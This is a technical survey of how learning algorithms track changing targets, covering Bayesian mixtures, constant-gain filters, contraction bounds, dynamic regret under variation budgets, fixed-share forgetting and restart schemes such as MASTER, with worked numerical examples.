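To see whether a static learner recovers when changes are rare, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 on the first toss, 0.3 on the next two, 0.7 on the next four, 0.3 on the next eight, and so on in blocks of doubling length. In the first million tosses the bias changes only 19 times. Each change uses 0.34 of the variation budget, measured in expected log loss over forecasts between 0.3 and 0.7, so the total is about 6.4. A Bayesian learner gives equal prior weights to two hypotheses, "always 0.7" and "always 0.3". At each toss one of them gives the correct probability, and the learner only has to find out which.

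Each head raises the log-odds of "always 0.7" by 0.85, and each tail lowers them by 0.85. The average change per toss is therefore (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.85, or 0.34, in a block with bias 0.7, and −0.34 in a block with bias 0.3. The average log-odds thus depend on the number of tosses so far with bias 0.7 minus the number with bias 0.3. At the ends of successive blocks this difference is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11, −21 and so on. Its size stays close to two-thirds of the length of the block that just ended, or one-third of the length of the next block.

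The eleventh block, for example, has bias 0.7 and runs from toss 1,024 to toss 2,047. When it begins, the difference is −341 and the log-odds average −116, so the learner is certain of the wrong bias, at odds of about 10⁵⁰ to 1. Cancelling this evidence takes about 341 tosses, a third of the block. During the other two-thirds, the log-odds climb to about 231 and the learner becomes certain of the right bias. Then the coin changes back, and the next block has twice as much evidence to cancel.

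Chance affects when the learner changes its answer, but this variation shrinks relative to the length of the block. In the eleventh block, the standard deviation of the delay is about 85 tosses, or a quarter of the average delay. In the twenty-first block, about a million tosses long, the learner is wrong for about 350,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 2,700. The learner also spends very little time in doubt. Each time it changes its answer, its probability for "always 0.7" lies between 1 and 99 per cent for about 27 tosses, however long the block. At a random moment, the learner is almost certainly sure of its answer, and about a third of the time that answer is wrong.

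The average divergence behaves in the same way. The share of tosses with bias 0.7 keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds. It passes one-half a third of the way into each block, and the closest hypothesis changes at those points. The share never converges, so there is no single law to which Berk's theorem could apply.

A larger class of static hypotheses does not solve the problem. If the learner considers every bias between 0 and 1, its forecast follows the overall frequency of heads, which swings between about 0.43 and 0.57. The learner is no longer certain of the wrong bias, but its forecast never comes near the true value of 0.7 or 0.3. It would need hypotheses that allow the bias to switch.

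The static learner's error rate depends on how long the coin stays the same compared with everything that came before. If each block is ρ times as long as the last, then by the same calculation the learner is wrong for a fraction 1/(1 + ρ) of each block. That fraction is one-third when blocks double in length and one-eleventh when they grow tenfold. When blocks have equal length, it is one-half in the long run, no better than guessing. With a fixed ratio above 1, changes become rarer, but the fraction does not shrink because the learner's recovery time grows as fast as the blocks. It goes to zero only if the ratio itself grows without limit, so that each new block is eventually far longer than all earlier ones combined.

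Random changes have a similar effect to the artificial doubling schedule. *Social Learning in non-stationary environments* (Boursier, Perchet and Scarsini, 2020) models consumers who read reviews of a product, decide whether to buy it, and post noisy reviews of their own. The product's quality changes with probability at most η in each round. Over T rounds, consumers who know that the quality can change lose total utility of order ηT ln(2/η) compared with consumers who always know the current quality. Consumers who treat the quality as fixed can lose utility of order T. With η = 0.001 and T = 100,000, the two expressions are about 760 and 100,000, ignoring constants that depend on the reviews and the product.

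Their proof relies on the same slow recovery. While the quality stays the same, the weight consumers give the other quality shrinks exponentially, and a single review can raise it by no more than a constant factor. After a change, consumers therefore need time proportional to the length of the previous block to recover, unless they had already spent a similar share of that block in error. The result shows only that such losses occur for some products and some patterns of change, but it does not depend on ever-growing blocks, since the time between changes has a fixed average. Real consumers seem to expect changes. Boursier and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 per cent of respondents paid attention only to reviews from the past two weeks.

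### What the static learner still achieves

The mixture inequality implies that the total log loss of the learner with two hypotheses exceeds that of the better hypothesis by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its static regret against them therefore stays small, even on the doubling-block coin.

Even the better fixed hypothesis predicts poorly. By the end of the twentieth block, after about 1.05 million tosses, it has had the wrong bias for a third of them, and each of those tosses adds an average of 0.34 nats to its loss. Its expected total loss is therefore about 118,000 nats higher than that of a forecaster who always knows the current bias. The learner's total loss is within 0.69 nats of this hypothesis's, so it does poorly too. Its average dynamic regret stays between 0.11 and 0.17 nats per toss indefinitely, so both average tracking and exact tracking fail. Bounded-error tracking holds, but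 only because both biases and all the learner's forecasts lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

A forecaster that always gives heads a 50 per cent chance loses 0.082 nats more per toss than one that knows the bias. The Bayesian learner, which uses every toss, therefore does worse than one that never learns. This does not contradict the guarantee, because "always 0.5" is not in the learner's class. Including every bias in the class would reduce the learner's average excess loss to between 0.073 and 0.082 nats per toss, plus a loss from learning that shrinks towards zero per toss. That is at best a small improvement on the constant forecast.

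The same reconciliation applies to the random walk. Over 1,000 steps, the best constant output in hindsight has an average squared distance of 1.67 from the target. The plain average's squared error, averaged over the same steps, is also about 1.67, so the learner does almost as well as the best constant output. But its errors start small and grow, and at step 1,000 its mean squared error is twice that average and still rising.

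## How slowly must the target move for a learner to follow it?

The plain average falls behind a random walk because its gain shrinks towards zero. A learner that holds its gain at a constant α stays within a bounded average distance of the same target, however long the walk lasts. Part of its error is lag, because the estimate still includes observations of where the target used to be. The rest is noise, because each update includes some of the newest observation's error. A larger gain reduces the lag but adds more noise.

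### Lag and noise under a constant gain

Let eₜ = mₜ − θₜ be the error after step t. When the target takes its step ηₜ, the error of the old estimate changes from eₜ₋₁ to eₜ₋₁ − ηₜ. The update then removes a fraction α of this error and adds α times the noise in the new observation:

eₜ = (1 − α)(eₜ₋₁ − ηₜ) + αεₜ.

The old error, the step and the noise are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the error variance S stops changing, which requires

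S = (1 − α)²(S + q) + α²r.

Solving for S gives

S = [(1 − α)²q + α²r]/(2α − α²).

The part with q is the lag and the part with r is the noise. For the running example, with q = 0.01 and r = 1, they come to:

| Gain | Lag | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4925 | 0.0050 | 0.4975 |
| 0.05 | 0.0926 | 0.0256 | 0.1182 |
| 0.1 | 0.0426 | 0.0526 | 0.0953 |
| 0.2 | 0.0178 | 0.1111 | 0.1289 |
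| 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.3333 | 0.3367 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For small gains the formula is close to q/(2α) + αr/2. This sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, at α = √(q/r), where it equals √(qr). In the running example, √(q/r) and √(qr) are both 0.1. The gain does not have to be exact. Half the best value raises the error by about a quarter, and twice the best value raises it by about a third, but a gain ten times too small makes the error five times as large.

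No learner can get much below 0.0953. The Kalman filter with the correct q and r is the best possible rule for this model under squared error, and its long-run error variance P solves P² + qP = qr. The solution is

P = (−q + √(q² + 4qr))/2,

or about 0.0951. The filter's gain settles at P/r, which is also 0.0951 here because r is 1. So after a while the optimal filter is itself a constant-gain learner. It differs only at the start, where with a very wide prior its gains are 1, 0.50 and 0.34, falling to 0.13 by the tenth step. The large early gains quickly remove the error of the starting value.

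The remaining 0.0951 is an error floor that exists because the target keeps moving. Neither more data nor a better model lowers it, but a slower target does, though only in proportion to the square root of q. If the typical step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, q falls by a factor of 100 and the floor by a factor of about ten, to 0.00995.

The optimal gain also has to account for the uncertainty in the learner's previous estimate. Park and colleagues derive a constant-gain rule from the random-walk model by treating that estimate as exactly right before each new step. This saves computation and yields the gain q/(q + r), which accounts for the target's latest step but not for the error already in the estimate. In the running example, this gain is 0.0099, about a tenth of the best gain, and the mean squared error is 0.50.

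A learner rarely knows q and r. Zhu points out that error bounds, which average over many possible runs, may give little guidance on tuning the gain in a single run. Zhu therefore adjusts the gain as data arrive, using estimates of the noise level and of the curvature of the loss.

Random steps partly cancel one another, but steps in a constant direction do not. Suppose the target moves by v at every step and the learner's model leaves this velocity out. The average error settles where e = (1 − α)(e − v), which puts the estimate behind the target by

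v(1 − α)/α.

A steady step of 0.1 is as large as the typical random step in the running example. At a gain of 0.1, it produces a lag of 0.9 and a mean squared error of 0.81 + 0.053, about nine times that for the random walk. The best constant gain for this target is about 0.28, which still leaves a mean squared error of 0.229.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, find the same kind of lag in a model of AI assistants. Each assistant keeps an exponentially weighted average of its user's values, with gain λ. In the continuous-time analysis, if the values move at a steady speed v, the average ends up lagging them by v/λ, regardless of how strongly the assistant influences the user. With the default gain of 0.1 and a drift of 0.002 per step, the lag is 0.02. The paper uses calculations and simulations rather than data from real users, but the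 lag follows from the averaging rule alone.

### A bound for contractive updates

The formulas above hold for a single number and a linear update. Vlaski and colleagues prove a bound for a much larger class of learners, including many forms of stochastic gradient descent. Their condition concerns what one update does to the distance from the current target. An update is mean-square contractive if

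E|mₜ − θₜ|² ≤ γ E|mₜ₋₁ − θₜ|² + δ, with γ < 1.

Here γ is the largest share of the old squared error that can survive the update, and δ limits the error that noise adds. The theorem makes two assumptions. The target moves as θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + ηₜ, where each step is independent of the target's previous position and has a mean square of at most ξ². And the same γ below 1 and the same finite δ must hold at every step. Then the long-run mean squared error is at most

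ξ²/(1 − √γ)² + δ/(1 − √γ).

If the steps also have mean zero and are independent of the learner's current error, the bound improves to

(ξ² + δ)/(1 − γ).

The proof of the second bound starts with the target's step, which adds at most ξ² to the mean squared error before the update. The step has mean zero and is independent of the error, so their cross term averages to zero. After the update, the mean squared error is at most γ times its value before the step, plus ξ² + δ. Repeating this gives the series (ξ² + δ)(1 + γ + γ² + …), whose sum is the bound, while the starting error shrinks by a factor of γ each time. With a steady drift, the cross term remains, and bounding it with a cruder inequality gives the larger bound.

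The bounds are quite tight in the running example. With a gain of 0.1, γ is 0.81 and both δ and ξ² are 0.01, so the bound is 0.105, about a tenth above the true value of 0.0953. For a steady step of 0.1, the first bound is 1.1 and the true value is 0.863.

For a fixed target, ξ is zero and the second bound becomes δ/(1 − γ). Drift only adds ξ²/(1 − γ) to it. Vlaski and colleagues use this to extend existing results about fixed targets to moving ones, since proofs of convergence often already establish the contraction. For small gains α, 1 − γ is proportional to α, so the penalty for drift grows as 1/α if the steps have mean zero and as 1/α² if they may be steady.

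The argument fails without contraction. If γ = 1, the error can grow by ξ² + δ at every step without limit. For example, the error of a learner with gain 0 on a random walk grows by q per step. If the gain α is above 2, γ = (1 − α)² exceeds 1. Each correction then overshoots the target by more than the original error, so the error grows exponentially even if the target does not move.

The theorem does not apply to the plain average. Its update at step t is contractive, with γ = (1 − 1/t)², but this factor approaches 1 as t grows, so no single bound below 1 holds for every step.

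Contraction can also fail in just one direction. Least mean squares, a standard adaptive filter, predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs and corrects the weights after each prediction error. Vlaski and colleagues find that, for small gains, γ is about 1 − 2αλ, where λ measures how much the inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least. If two inputs always have the same value, λ is zero and the output depends only on the sum of their two weights. The difference between the weights can then change by any amount without affecting the data. The filter still predicts well as long as the two inputs stay equal, but the data don't determine either weight on its own.

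Kumar and colleagues bound the tracking error without assuming a linear update or a loss with a single well-curved minimum. They assume that the target moves more slowly than the algorithm by a factor ϵ, and that small deviations from the moving equilibrium die away exponentially at some rate β. Their bound on the root mean square error holds at every step, not only in the long run. It includes a lag proportional to ϵ/β, a noise term that for small gains is proportional to the square root of the gain, and a starting error that dies away. The noise term also grows with the number of parameters d, as fast as d to the power 2.5, so the bound may be very loose for large models. They can guarantee the stability they need only if the target is slow enough compared with the algorithm, and they argue that tracking is impossible without some condition of this sort.

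How much does a slower target help when its drift may be steady? In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021), the mean squared error of a gradient method with constant gain settles, up to a constant factor, at no more than

ασ²/μ + (ξ/(μα))²,

where σ² is the noise variance of the gradient and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Choosing the best gain makes this proportional to (ξσ²/μ²) to the power 2/3. If the drift falls to an eighth, the squared error therefore falls to a quarter. When drift is very large compared with noise, the best gain is about as large as stability permits, as it would be without any noise. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) has a similar bound for stochastic gradient descent, and describes the drift and noise terms as irreducible at a constant gain.

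These bounds assume a limit on the drift per step. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) instead uses the target's total movement W over T steps. The target is a vector that a linear map plus a constant leaves unchanged, and the map changes over time. The total squared error is at most the sum of a starting term, a noise term proportional to αT when the gain α is small, and a lag term proportional to W/α². If the target slows down enough that W grows more slowly than T, a gain proportional to the cube root of W/T makes the average noise and lag per step go to zero, so tracking can have no error floor.

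### When the drift fades

Suppose the target moves by t^(−b) at step t, always in the same direction, while the observations have the same noise as before. The steps have constant size when b = 0, and they shrink faster as b increases.

As on the random walk, the plain average at time t leaves out a share (j − 1)/t of the step that the target took at time j. Its lag is therefore

[0·1^(−b) + 1·2^(−b) + 2·3^(−b) + … + (t − 1)·t^(−b)]/t.

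For b = 1 the terms in the bracket are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They approach 1, so their average does too, and the lag of the plain average behind the target approaches 1 unit. For b below 1 the lag is about t^(1−b)/(2 − b), which grows without limit, and for b above 1 it goes to zero. The noise in the plain average has variance r/t, which goes to zero for every b, so the total error goes to zero only if b is above 1.

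That is a modest achievement, because for b above 1 the steps have a finite sum. The target itself converges, and the average of a convergent sequence always goes to the same limit. For b = 1 or less the target travels without limit. (A target with steps of 1/(t ln t) also travels without limit, but so slowly that the lag of the plain average still goes to zero.)

A gain that shrinks more slowly than 1/t can do better. Let the gain at step t be t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. Such a gain changes so little from one step to the next that the constant-gain formulas apply with its current value. The lag is then about t^(−b)/t^(−a), or t^(a−b), and the noise has variance of about rt^(−a)/2. The mean squared error is roughly

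t^(−2(b−a)) + (r/2)t^(−a).

Both terms tend to zero if 0 < a < b, so a learner with such a gain tracks the target exactly in the limit, even though the target keeps moving. A larger a makes the noise term shrink faster and the lag term more slowly. Their sum falls fastest when the two exponents are equal, so 2(b − a) = a, or a = 2b/3. For b between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is then of order t^(−2b/3). This is the same two-thirds power as in the bound for steady drift, with t^(−b) in place of the drift.

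After a million steps, with r = 1, the difference between the two learners is large:

| b | Distance the target has travelled | Lag of the plain average | Root mean square error with gain t^(−2b/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 42,000 | 18,000 | 0.37 |
| 1/2 | 2,000 | 667 | 0.12 |
| 3/4 | 123 | 25 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 14.4 | 1.0 | 0.012 |

The learner needs some idea of b to choose its gain. If a is too small, the learner still tracks the target exactly, but the noise fades slowly. If a equals b, the lag stays at 1, and if a is greater than b, the lag grows and the learner loses the target.

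For gains of this form, Robbins and Monro's conditions for a fixed target require a to be above 1/2 and at most 1. If b is 1/2 or less, every such a exceeds b, so every such gain that meets the conditions fails to track this moving target.

The target is easier to follow when its steps have random directions. If the step at time t has mean zero and standard deviation t^(−b), the constant-gain formula gives a lag variance of about t^(a−2b)/2. The best choice is now a = b, which for b between 0 and 1 gives a mean squared error of order t^(−b) instead of t^(−2b/3). The plain average tracks this target exactly if b is above 1/2, which is again when the target itself converges.

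As b approaches 0, both rates approach a constant, and the error floor returns. A learner that does not model the direction of the movement can track these targets exactly only if their drift shrinks to zero, though it can shrink as slowly as any negative power of t.

### A target that the learner can lose

In the running example, every observation measures the target's position, so an estimate that is further off gets a larger correction. Many sensors don't measure position. *Bayesian Tracking of a Diffusing Target in Two and Three Dimensions* (McCulloch and Nahum, 2026) studies a case where the target could be anywhere in a large space and most detections are false.

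The target hops at random on a grid with L sites along each side and edges that wrap around. At each step it moves to each neighbouring site with probability D and otherwise stays where it is. A sensor at each site reports 1 with probability p₀ if the site is empty and with a higher probability p₁ if the target is there. Otherwise it reports 0. On a 96 by 96 grid with p₀ = 0.5, about 4,600 empty sites report 1 at every step.

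The learner holds a probability for each site. At every step it first spreads these probabilities according to the hopping rule. It then multiplies the probability of each site that reported a detection by e^Δ′ and rescales the total to one. The correct value of Δ′ is the contrast of the measurements,

Δ = ln[p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁))].

If p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.85, the contrast is 1.73 and a detection multiplies a site's probability by 5.7. A learner with Δ′ above Δ is overconfident in the measurements, and one with Δ′ below Δ is underconfident. Tracking succeeds if the typical distance between the learner's candidate positions and the target stays within a bound that does not depend on the grid's size. It fails if that distance grows in proportion to the grid.

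In two dimensions, McCulloch and Nahum find that a learner with the correct model succeeds at any contrast Δ above zero. But when the contrast is low, the uncertainty about the position grows roughly as exp(16πD/Δ²). For D = 0.0375, this factor is about 7 at a contrast of 1 and about 1,900 at a contrast of 0.5, so at the lower contrast the guarantee is of little use on a grid a few hundred sites wide.

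A learner that overestimates the contrast can lose a target it could otherwise follow. In one set of simulations, the learner assumed a contrast of 1.73 (a detection probability of 85 per cent) while the true contrast varied. It tracked the target when the true contrast was above about 0.81 (69 per cent) and failed below that. The change from success to failure becomes sharper as the grid grows, like a phase transition in physics. A learner that assumed the correct contrast would have succeeded on both sides of the threshold.

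The failed learner concentrates its probability on a small area, usually in the wrong place. This happens because the target could have taken an enormous number of paths, and some of them pass by chance through many more false detections than average. If the learner gives each detection too much weight, one of these paths outweighs the path that the target really took.

In three dimensions, even a learner with the correct model fails to track the target if the measurements are too weak. This may be because two independent random walkers keep meeting on a line or a plane but may never meet again in three dimensions, so a candidate path that has left the target is less likely to find it again. For a learner with the correct model, the outcome depends essentially on one number, which for weak signals is proportional to Δ²/D. The learner therefore needs only half the squared contrast to follow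 a target that diffuses half as fast.

In three dimensions, there is also a second kind of failure, in which the probability spreads over the whole grid. McCulloch and Nahum produced both kinds by changing only the contrast that the learner assumed. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.76, a learner that assumed the correct contrast succeeded. When the assumed contrast was far too low, the detections had too little effect to stop the probability from spreading over the whole grid. When it was far too high, the probability became concentrated on a wrong position.

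With the sensor grid in three dimensions, too little confidence in the measurements can make the learner lose the target completely. A wrong constant gain in the running example is much less harmful. Any gain above 0 and up to 1 keeps the error bounded, because the correction grows with the error.

A wrong model can make a learner lose a target it would otherwise follow, but it cannot make tracking succeed where the correct model fails. McCulloch and Nahum's argument scores a learner by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the target's true path. Averaged over possible targets and measurements, the correct model's score is at least as high as any other model's, because the difference is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. To follow a target that the correct model loses, a wrong model would need a higher average score. So if the correct model fails for a given target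 and set of sensors, every assumed contrast fails too.

Theoretical arguments from statistical physics, some exact identities and simulations support the overall picture, but there is no complete proof. In three dimensions, the largest simulated grids were much less than ten times as wide as the smallest. It is also unclear what kind of transition occurs for the correct model. Theory suggests an unusually gradual onset, but the simulations look like an ordinary transition.

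A learner that starts with the wrong contrast or diffusion constant may still recover. McCulloch and Nahum argue that it can tell from how its own probabilities behave when it is tracking the target, so it can try different values until it succeeds. Given enough data, this search succeeds in exactly the cases where a learner with the correct model would. It may be impractical if the model has many parameters, or if data or computing power is scarce.

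## What can be guaranteed when the changes follow no known pattern?

The guarantees so far assume something about how the target moves, such as a law for its steps or a limit on their size. In some environments, neither assumption holds. For example, a price may stay the same for months and then jump, without anyone being able to assign the jump a probability. A learner can still have a guarantee if the total change over the horizon is limited.

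### Dynamic regret under a variation budget

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) limits how much the losses can change in total to a variation budget V. It uses worst-case dynamic regret to measure a learner's performance. Dynamic regret is the learner's excess loss compared with choosing the best output at every step. The worst case is the largest regret that any sequence of losses within the budget can cause once the learner's rule is fixed.

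If V grows more slowly than T, a suitable learner can bring average regret per step down to zero. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret of every learner. The budget does not restrict when or how the changes happen. For example, a target that moves back and forth between 0 and 1 in steps of t^(−1/2) never settles, but it uses a budget of only about 2,000 in a million steps. A target whose typical step never shrinks, like the random walk, uses a budget in proportion to T, which agrees with the error floor found in the last section.

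How fast the average falls depends on the losses and on what the learner observes. A convex loss never curves downward, and a strongly convex one curves upward at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. After each step the learner receives either a noisy gradient or a noisy value of the loss at the output it chose. Besbes and colleagues find these rates for the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee, ignoring constants:

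| Losses | Feedback | Fixed environment | Changing environment | Regret per step for T = 1,000,000 and V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy gradient | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 0.022 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | ln T | √(VT) | 0.003 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy loss value | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 0.022 |

Even a budget that stays constant as T grows makes the problem harder. With V = 1 and a million steps, the rate for convex losses is 10,000, compared with 1,000 in a fixed environment. The two rates match only when the budget shrinks as fast as 1/√T, to about 0.001 for a million steps.

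### Blocks too short to tell apart

To see where V^(1/3)T^(2/3) comes from, suppose the opponent divides the T steps into blocks of n steps. Before each block, the opponent tosses a fair coin to decide whether output A or output B will be better in that block, by a margin δ. The learner observes the losses with noise of variance 1, and earlier blocks give it no information about the current one.

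Each of the T/n blocks can change the losses by about δ, so the budget V limits the margin δ to at most about Vn/T. Because of the noise, each observation provides only about δ² nats of evidence, ignoring constants, and a whole block provides about nδ². While this total stays below about 1, no rule can reliably tell which output is better. Besbes and colleagues use the standard result that if the divergence between two cases is at most β nats, any rule gives the wrong answer in at least one of them with probability at least e^(−β)/4, which is 9 per cent for β = 1.

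The opponent does best with the longest blocks that still hide the answer. Setting nδ² = 1 and δ = Vn/T gives

n = (T/V)^(2/3) and δ = (V/T)^(1/3).

The learner chooses the worse output on a fixed share of the steps and loses δ each time, so its total regret is of order Tδ, or V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, the blocks last about 2,150 steps and the margin is about 0.022. The 464 blocks together use the whole budget of 10. Ignoring constants, the learner loses about 0.02 per step, or about 21,500 in total. Doubling the block length would double the margin, but each block would then provide 8 nats of evidence and the learner would soon find the better output. Halving the block length would make the better output even harder to identify, but it would also halve the margin and the loss.

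*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) uses the same construction for linear bandits, where the learner observes only the reward of the option it chose and that reward is a weighted sum of d features. The lower bound becomes d^(2/3)V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

Strong convexity helps because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so missing the minimum by δ raises the loss by only about δ². Besbes and colleagues also measure the budget differently in this case. They count only changes in the region that the minima span, where moving the minimum by δ again changes the loss by about δ². The two conditions become (T/n)δ² = V and nδ² = 1, which give blocks of √(T/V) steps and a total regret of √(VT). In the example, the blocks last 316 steps and the regret is about 0.003 per step.

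The proofs establish the exact rate at which regret grows with T and V, but their constants are too far apart to estimate its size closely in a particular problem. For convex losses and gradient noise of variance 1, the constant in the lower bound is about 1/220, so the lower bound on regret in the example is only 98. The constant in the matching upper bound is at least 4, so the upper bound is more than 86,000.

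### Restarts and windows

A learner reaches these rates by forgetting old data at the right speed. The simplest method is to take an algorithm with low static regret and restart it every n steps. Within one block, let the losses change by Vⱼ in total. The output that was best at the start of the block can become worse by at most Vⱼ, and the lowest achievable loss can fall by at most Vⱼ. Holding the initial best output therefore costs at most 2Vⱼ per step more than the moving best one. If the algorithm's static regret over n steps is about √n, the total dynamic regret is at most about

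(T/n)√n + 2nV.

The first term is the loss from starting over in every block, and the second is the loss from change within blocks. They balance when n is about (T/V)^(2/3), the same length as the opponent's blocks. Besbes and colleagues show that plain gradient descent with a constant gain proportional to (V/T)^(1/3) does equally well, so a learner can meet the bound without restarts.

A sliding window drops its oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. On the random walk with q = 0.01 and r = 1, the average of the last w observations has exactly the error that the plain average had after w steps. The plain average's mean squared error was lowest after 17 steps, at 0.111, and a window of 17 keeps the error at that level. The best constant gain does slightly better, at 0.095. Restarting the plain average every 45 steps, about the best interval, gives an average error of 0.17, because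 each restart discards useful recent data along with outdated data.

All these methods need V or something like it in advance. Suppose the learner restarts at the rate suited to a constant budget, but the true budget grows as T^(1/4). For strongly convex losses with noisy values, Besbes and colleagues calculate that its regret can grow as T^(11/12), compared with T^(3/4) under the right tuning. If the true budget grows as fast as T^(1/3), the average regret is no longer guaranteed to vanish.

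### Fixed share

A Bayesian learner can forget without discarding any data if it believes that the right hypothesis may change. Herbster and Warmuth's fixed-share rule of 1998 does this by adding one operation to Bayes' rule. After each update, every hypothesis gives up a share h of its weight, which the rule divides equally among the others. With two hypotheses, a weight p becomes

p′ = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p).

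Since p lies between 0 and 1, p′ lies between h and 1 − h. The absolute value of the learner's log-odds before each observation therefore never exceeds ln((1 − h)/h), however long the evidence has favored one hypothesis.

For h = 0.01, the cap on the log-odds is ln 99, or about 4.6. On the doubling-block coin, whose bias switches between 0.7 and 0.3, the evidence after a switch moves the log-odds by an average of 0.34 per toss. That evidence alone would take about 14 tosses to cancel 4.6, but the actual delay averages roughly ten because the sharing also pulls the weights back towards one half at every step. The static learner needed a third of every block.

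The mixture inequality gives a guarantee for the rule. Fixed share is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over every possible sequence of hypotheses, in which each switch has probability h. With N hypotheses, a sequence with k switches has prior weight

(1/N) × (h/(N − 1))ᵏ × (1 − h)^(T−1−k).

The learner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the best such sequence by at most

ln N + k ln((N − 1)/h) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − h)).

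The bound holds for every sequence of observations, so the switches need not be random. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with T, but the learner needs to store only N weights.

A larger h reduces the loss from each switch but increases the loss while nothing changes. Over the first twenty blocks of the doubling-block coin, the static learner lost about 118,000 nats more than a forecaster who knew the bias. With h = 0.01, the bound on this excess loss is about 10,600 nats, nearly all of it from assigning probability to switches that don't happen. If the learner sets h to the true frequency of switches, 19 in about a million tosses, the bound falls to about 230 nats. The log-odds can then reach 10.9, and a recovery takes about 32 tosses. Average tracking requires h to fall as the horizon grows, because the bound per toss never drops below about h.

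*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1991) describes an older rule by Littlestone and Warmuth with a similar purpose. The rule predicts by weighted majority vote and keeps every hypothesis's weight above a minimum, so that any hypothesis can regain influence. If the target changes k times, the limit on mistakes rises by about a factor of k, so it is of little use when the target may change a little at every step.

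### Slowly drifting concepts

Helmbold and Long study this case for yes-or-no questions. A concept is a rule that answers yes or no for every input. At each step, the learner receives a random input, predicts the current concept's answer and then sees the correct answer. The concept may change before the next step, but the old and new concepts disagree on a random input with probability at most v. An opponent fixes the whole sequence of concepts before the first input arrives.

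The difficulty also depends on the VC dimension d of the concept class, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Learning a fixed concept to an error rate of ε takes about d/ε examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A concept that drifts by up to v per example can move by up to vd/ε in that time. The old examples remain useful only if this movement stays below about ε, so v can be at most about ε²/d.

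Helmbold and Long prove that a simple window achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The learner keeps roughly the latest (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples and predicts with the concept in its class that disagrees with the fewest of them. Its probability of a mistake is then at most ε whenever v is below a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Finding that concept can take a great deal of computation, so Helmbold and Long also give a faster, approximate method, which tolerates drift only up to a constant times ε²/(d² ln(1/ε)).

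An example with a water truck explains the lower bound. The truck drives slowly along a dusty road, either empty or spraying. Every minute somebody picks a random point on the road, and the learner has to predict whether it is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The learner can only guess at the first point behind the truck, but once it has seen that point, it knows whether the truck is spraying. With n trucks on n roads, it has to guess once for each road. By this argument, no learner, even with unlimited computing power, can keep its error rate at ε for half-spaces (one side of a straight boundary) or axis-aligned boxes in n dimensions, two standard classes, if the rate of change v exceeds a constant times ε²/n.

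Equivalently, the error rate grows roughly as the square root of the drift, so cutting the drift to a quarter only halves the error rate. The constants are again very loose. For half-planes (d = 3) and an error rate of 10 per cent, the explicit version of the theorem requires a window of about 43,500 examples and guarantees success only for drift below two in ten million per step. The lower bound rules out success only for drift above 27 per cent per step.

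### Forgetting without knowing the budget

When the best rate of forgetting is unknown, a learner can run several predictors with different memory lengths and favour whichever has recently performed best. Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics with No Regret*, use this method for a small flying robot that follows a moving target. An "agile" predictor learns and forgets quickly, which suits erratic targets, and an "accurate" one learns slowly but captures smooth paths better. A selection rule shifts probability towards the predictor with the lower loss. In their tests, the tracking error matched that of a well-tuned single predictor or was up to 25 per cent lower. Their theorem guarantees that average regret vanishes only if the target's behaviour never switches and the predictors' learning error is zero. Otherwise,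 regret grows with the learning error and, less than proportionally, with the number of switches.

This kind of selection works well when every observation shows how each predictor would have done. In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, so if a poor option improves after the learner has stopped trying it, the learner has no data that would show the change.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, designed a method called MASTER for this problem. It takes an existing algorithm for fixed environments and decides when to restart it. The base algorithm has to supply an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. While the environment is nearly fixed, this estimate must not fall below the best reward by more than the amount of drift. The rewards that the algorithm collects over t steps must also come within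 about ρ(t) of the estimate on average, where ρ(t) is typically proportional to 1/√t. Many standard algorithms meet these conditions. MASTER then works as follows:

1. It divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps.
2. Within a block of 2ⁿ steps, it runs one copy of the base algorithm for the whole block and schedules shorter copies at random. For each shorter length 2ᵐ, it cuts the block into intervals of that length and starts a fresh copy in each with probability ρ(2ⁿ)/ρ(2ᵐ). In a block of 1,024 steps, there are 64 intervals of 16 steps. Each gets a copy with probability 1/8, so about eight such copies run.
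3. At every step, the shortest copy scheduled for that moment makes the decision and learns from the result. All others pause.
4. When a copy finishes, MASTER compares its average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. If the reward is much higher, some option must have improved, and MASTER restarts from a block of one step.
5. At every step, it also checks whether rewards since the start of the block have fallen far below the optimistic estimates. If so, the options in use must have become worse, and it restarts.

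The short copies start without history, so they try neglected options again. They can detect large changes quickly, while the longer copies have enough data to detect small ones. Shorter copies use a smaller share of the time available to them, which limits the loss from this repeated exploration.

Wei and Luo state that MASTER's regret is at most of order

min{√(LT), V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T},

up to logarithms, without knowledge of V or of L, which is one plus the number of changes. Few large changes are easier than many small ones. For a million steps with V = 10, ten jumps of size 1 give √(LT) ≈ 3,300, whereas the second expression is about 22,500.

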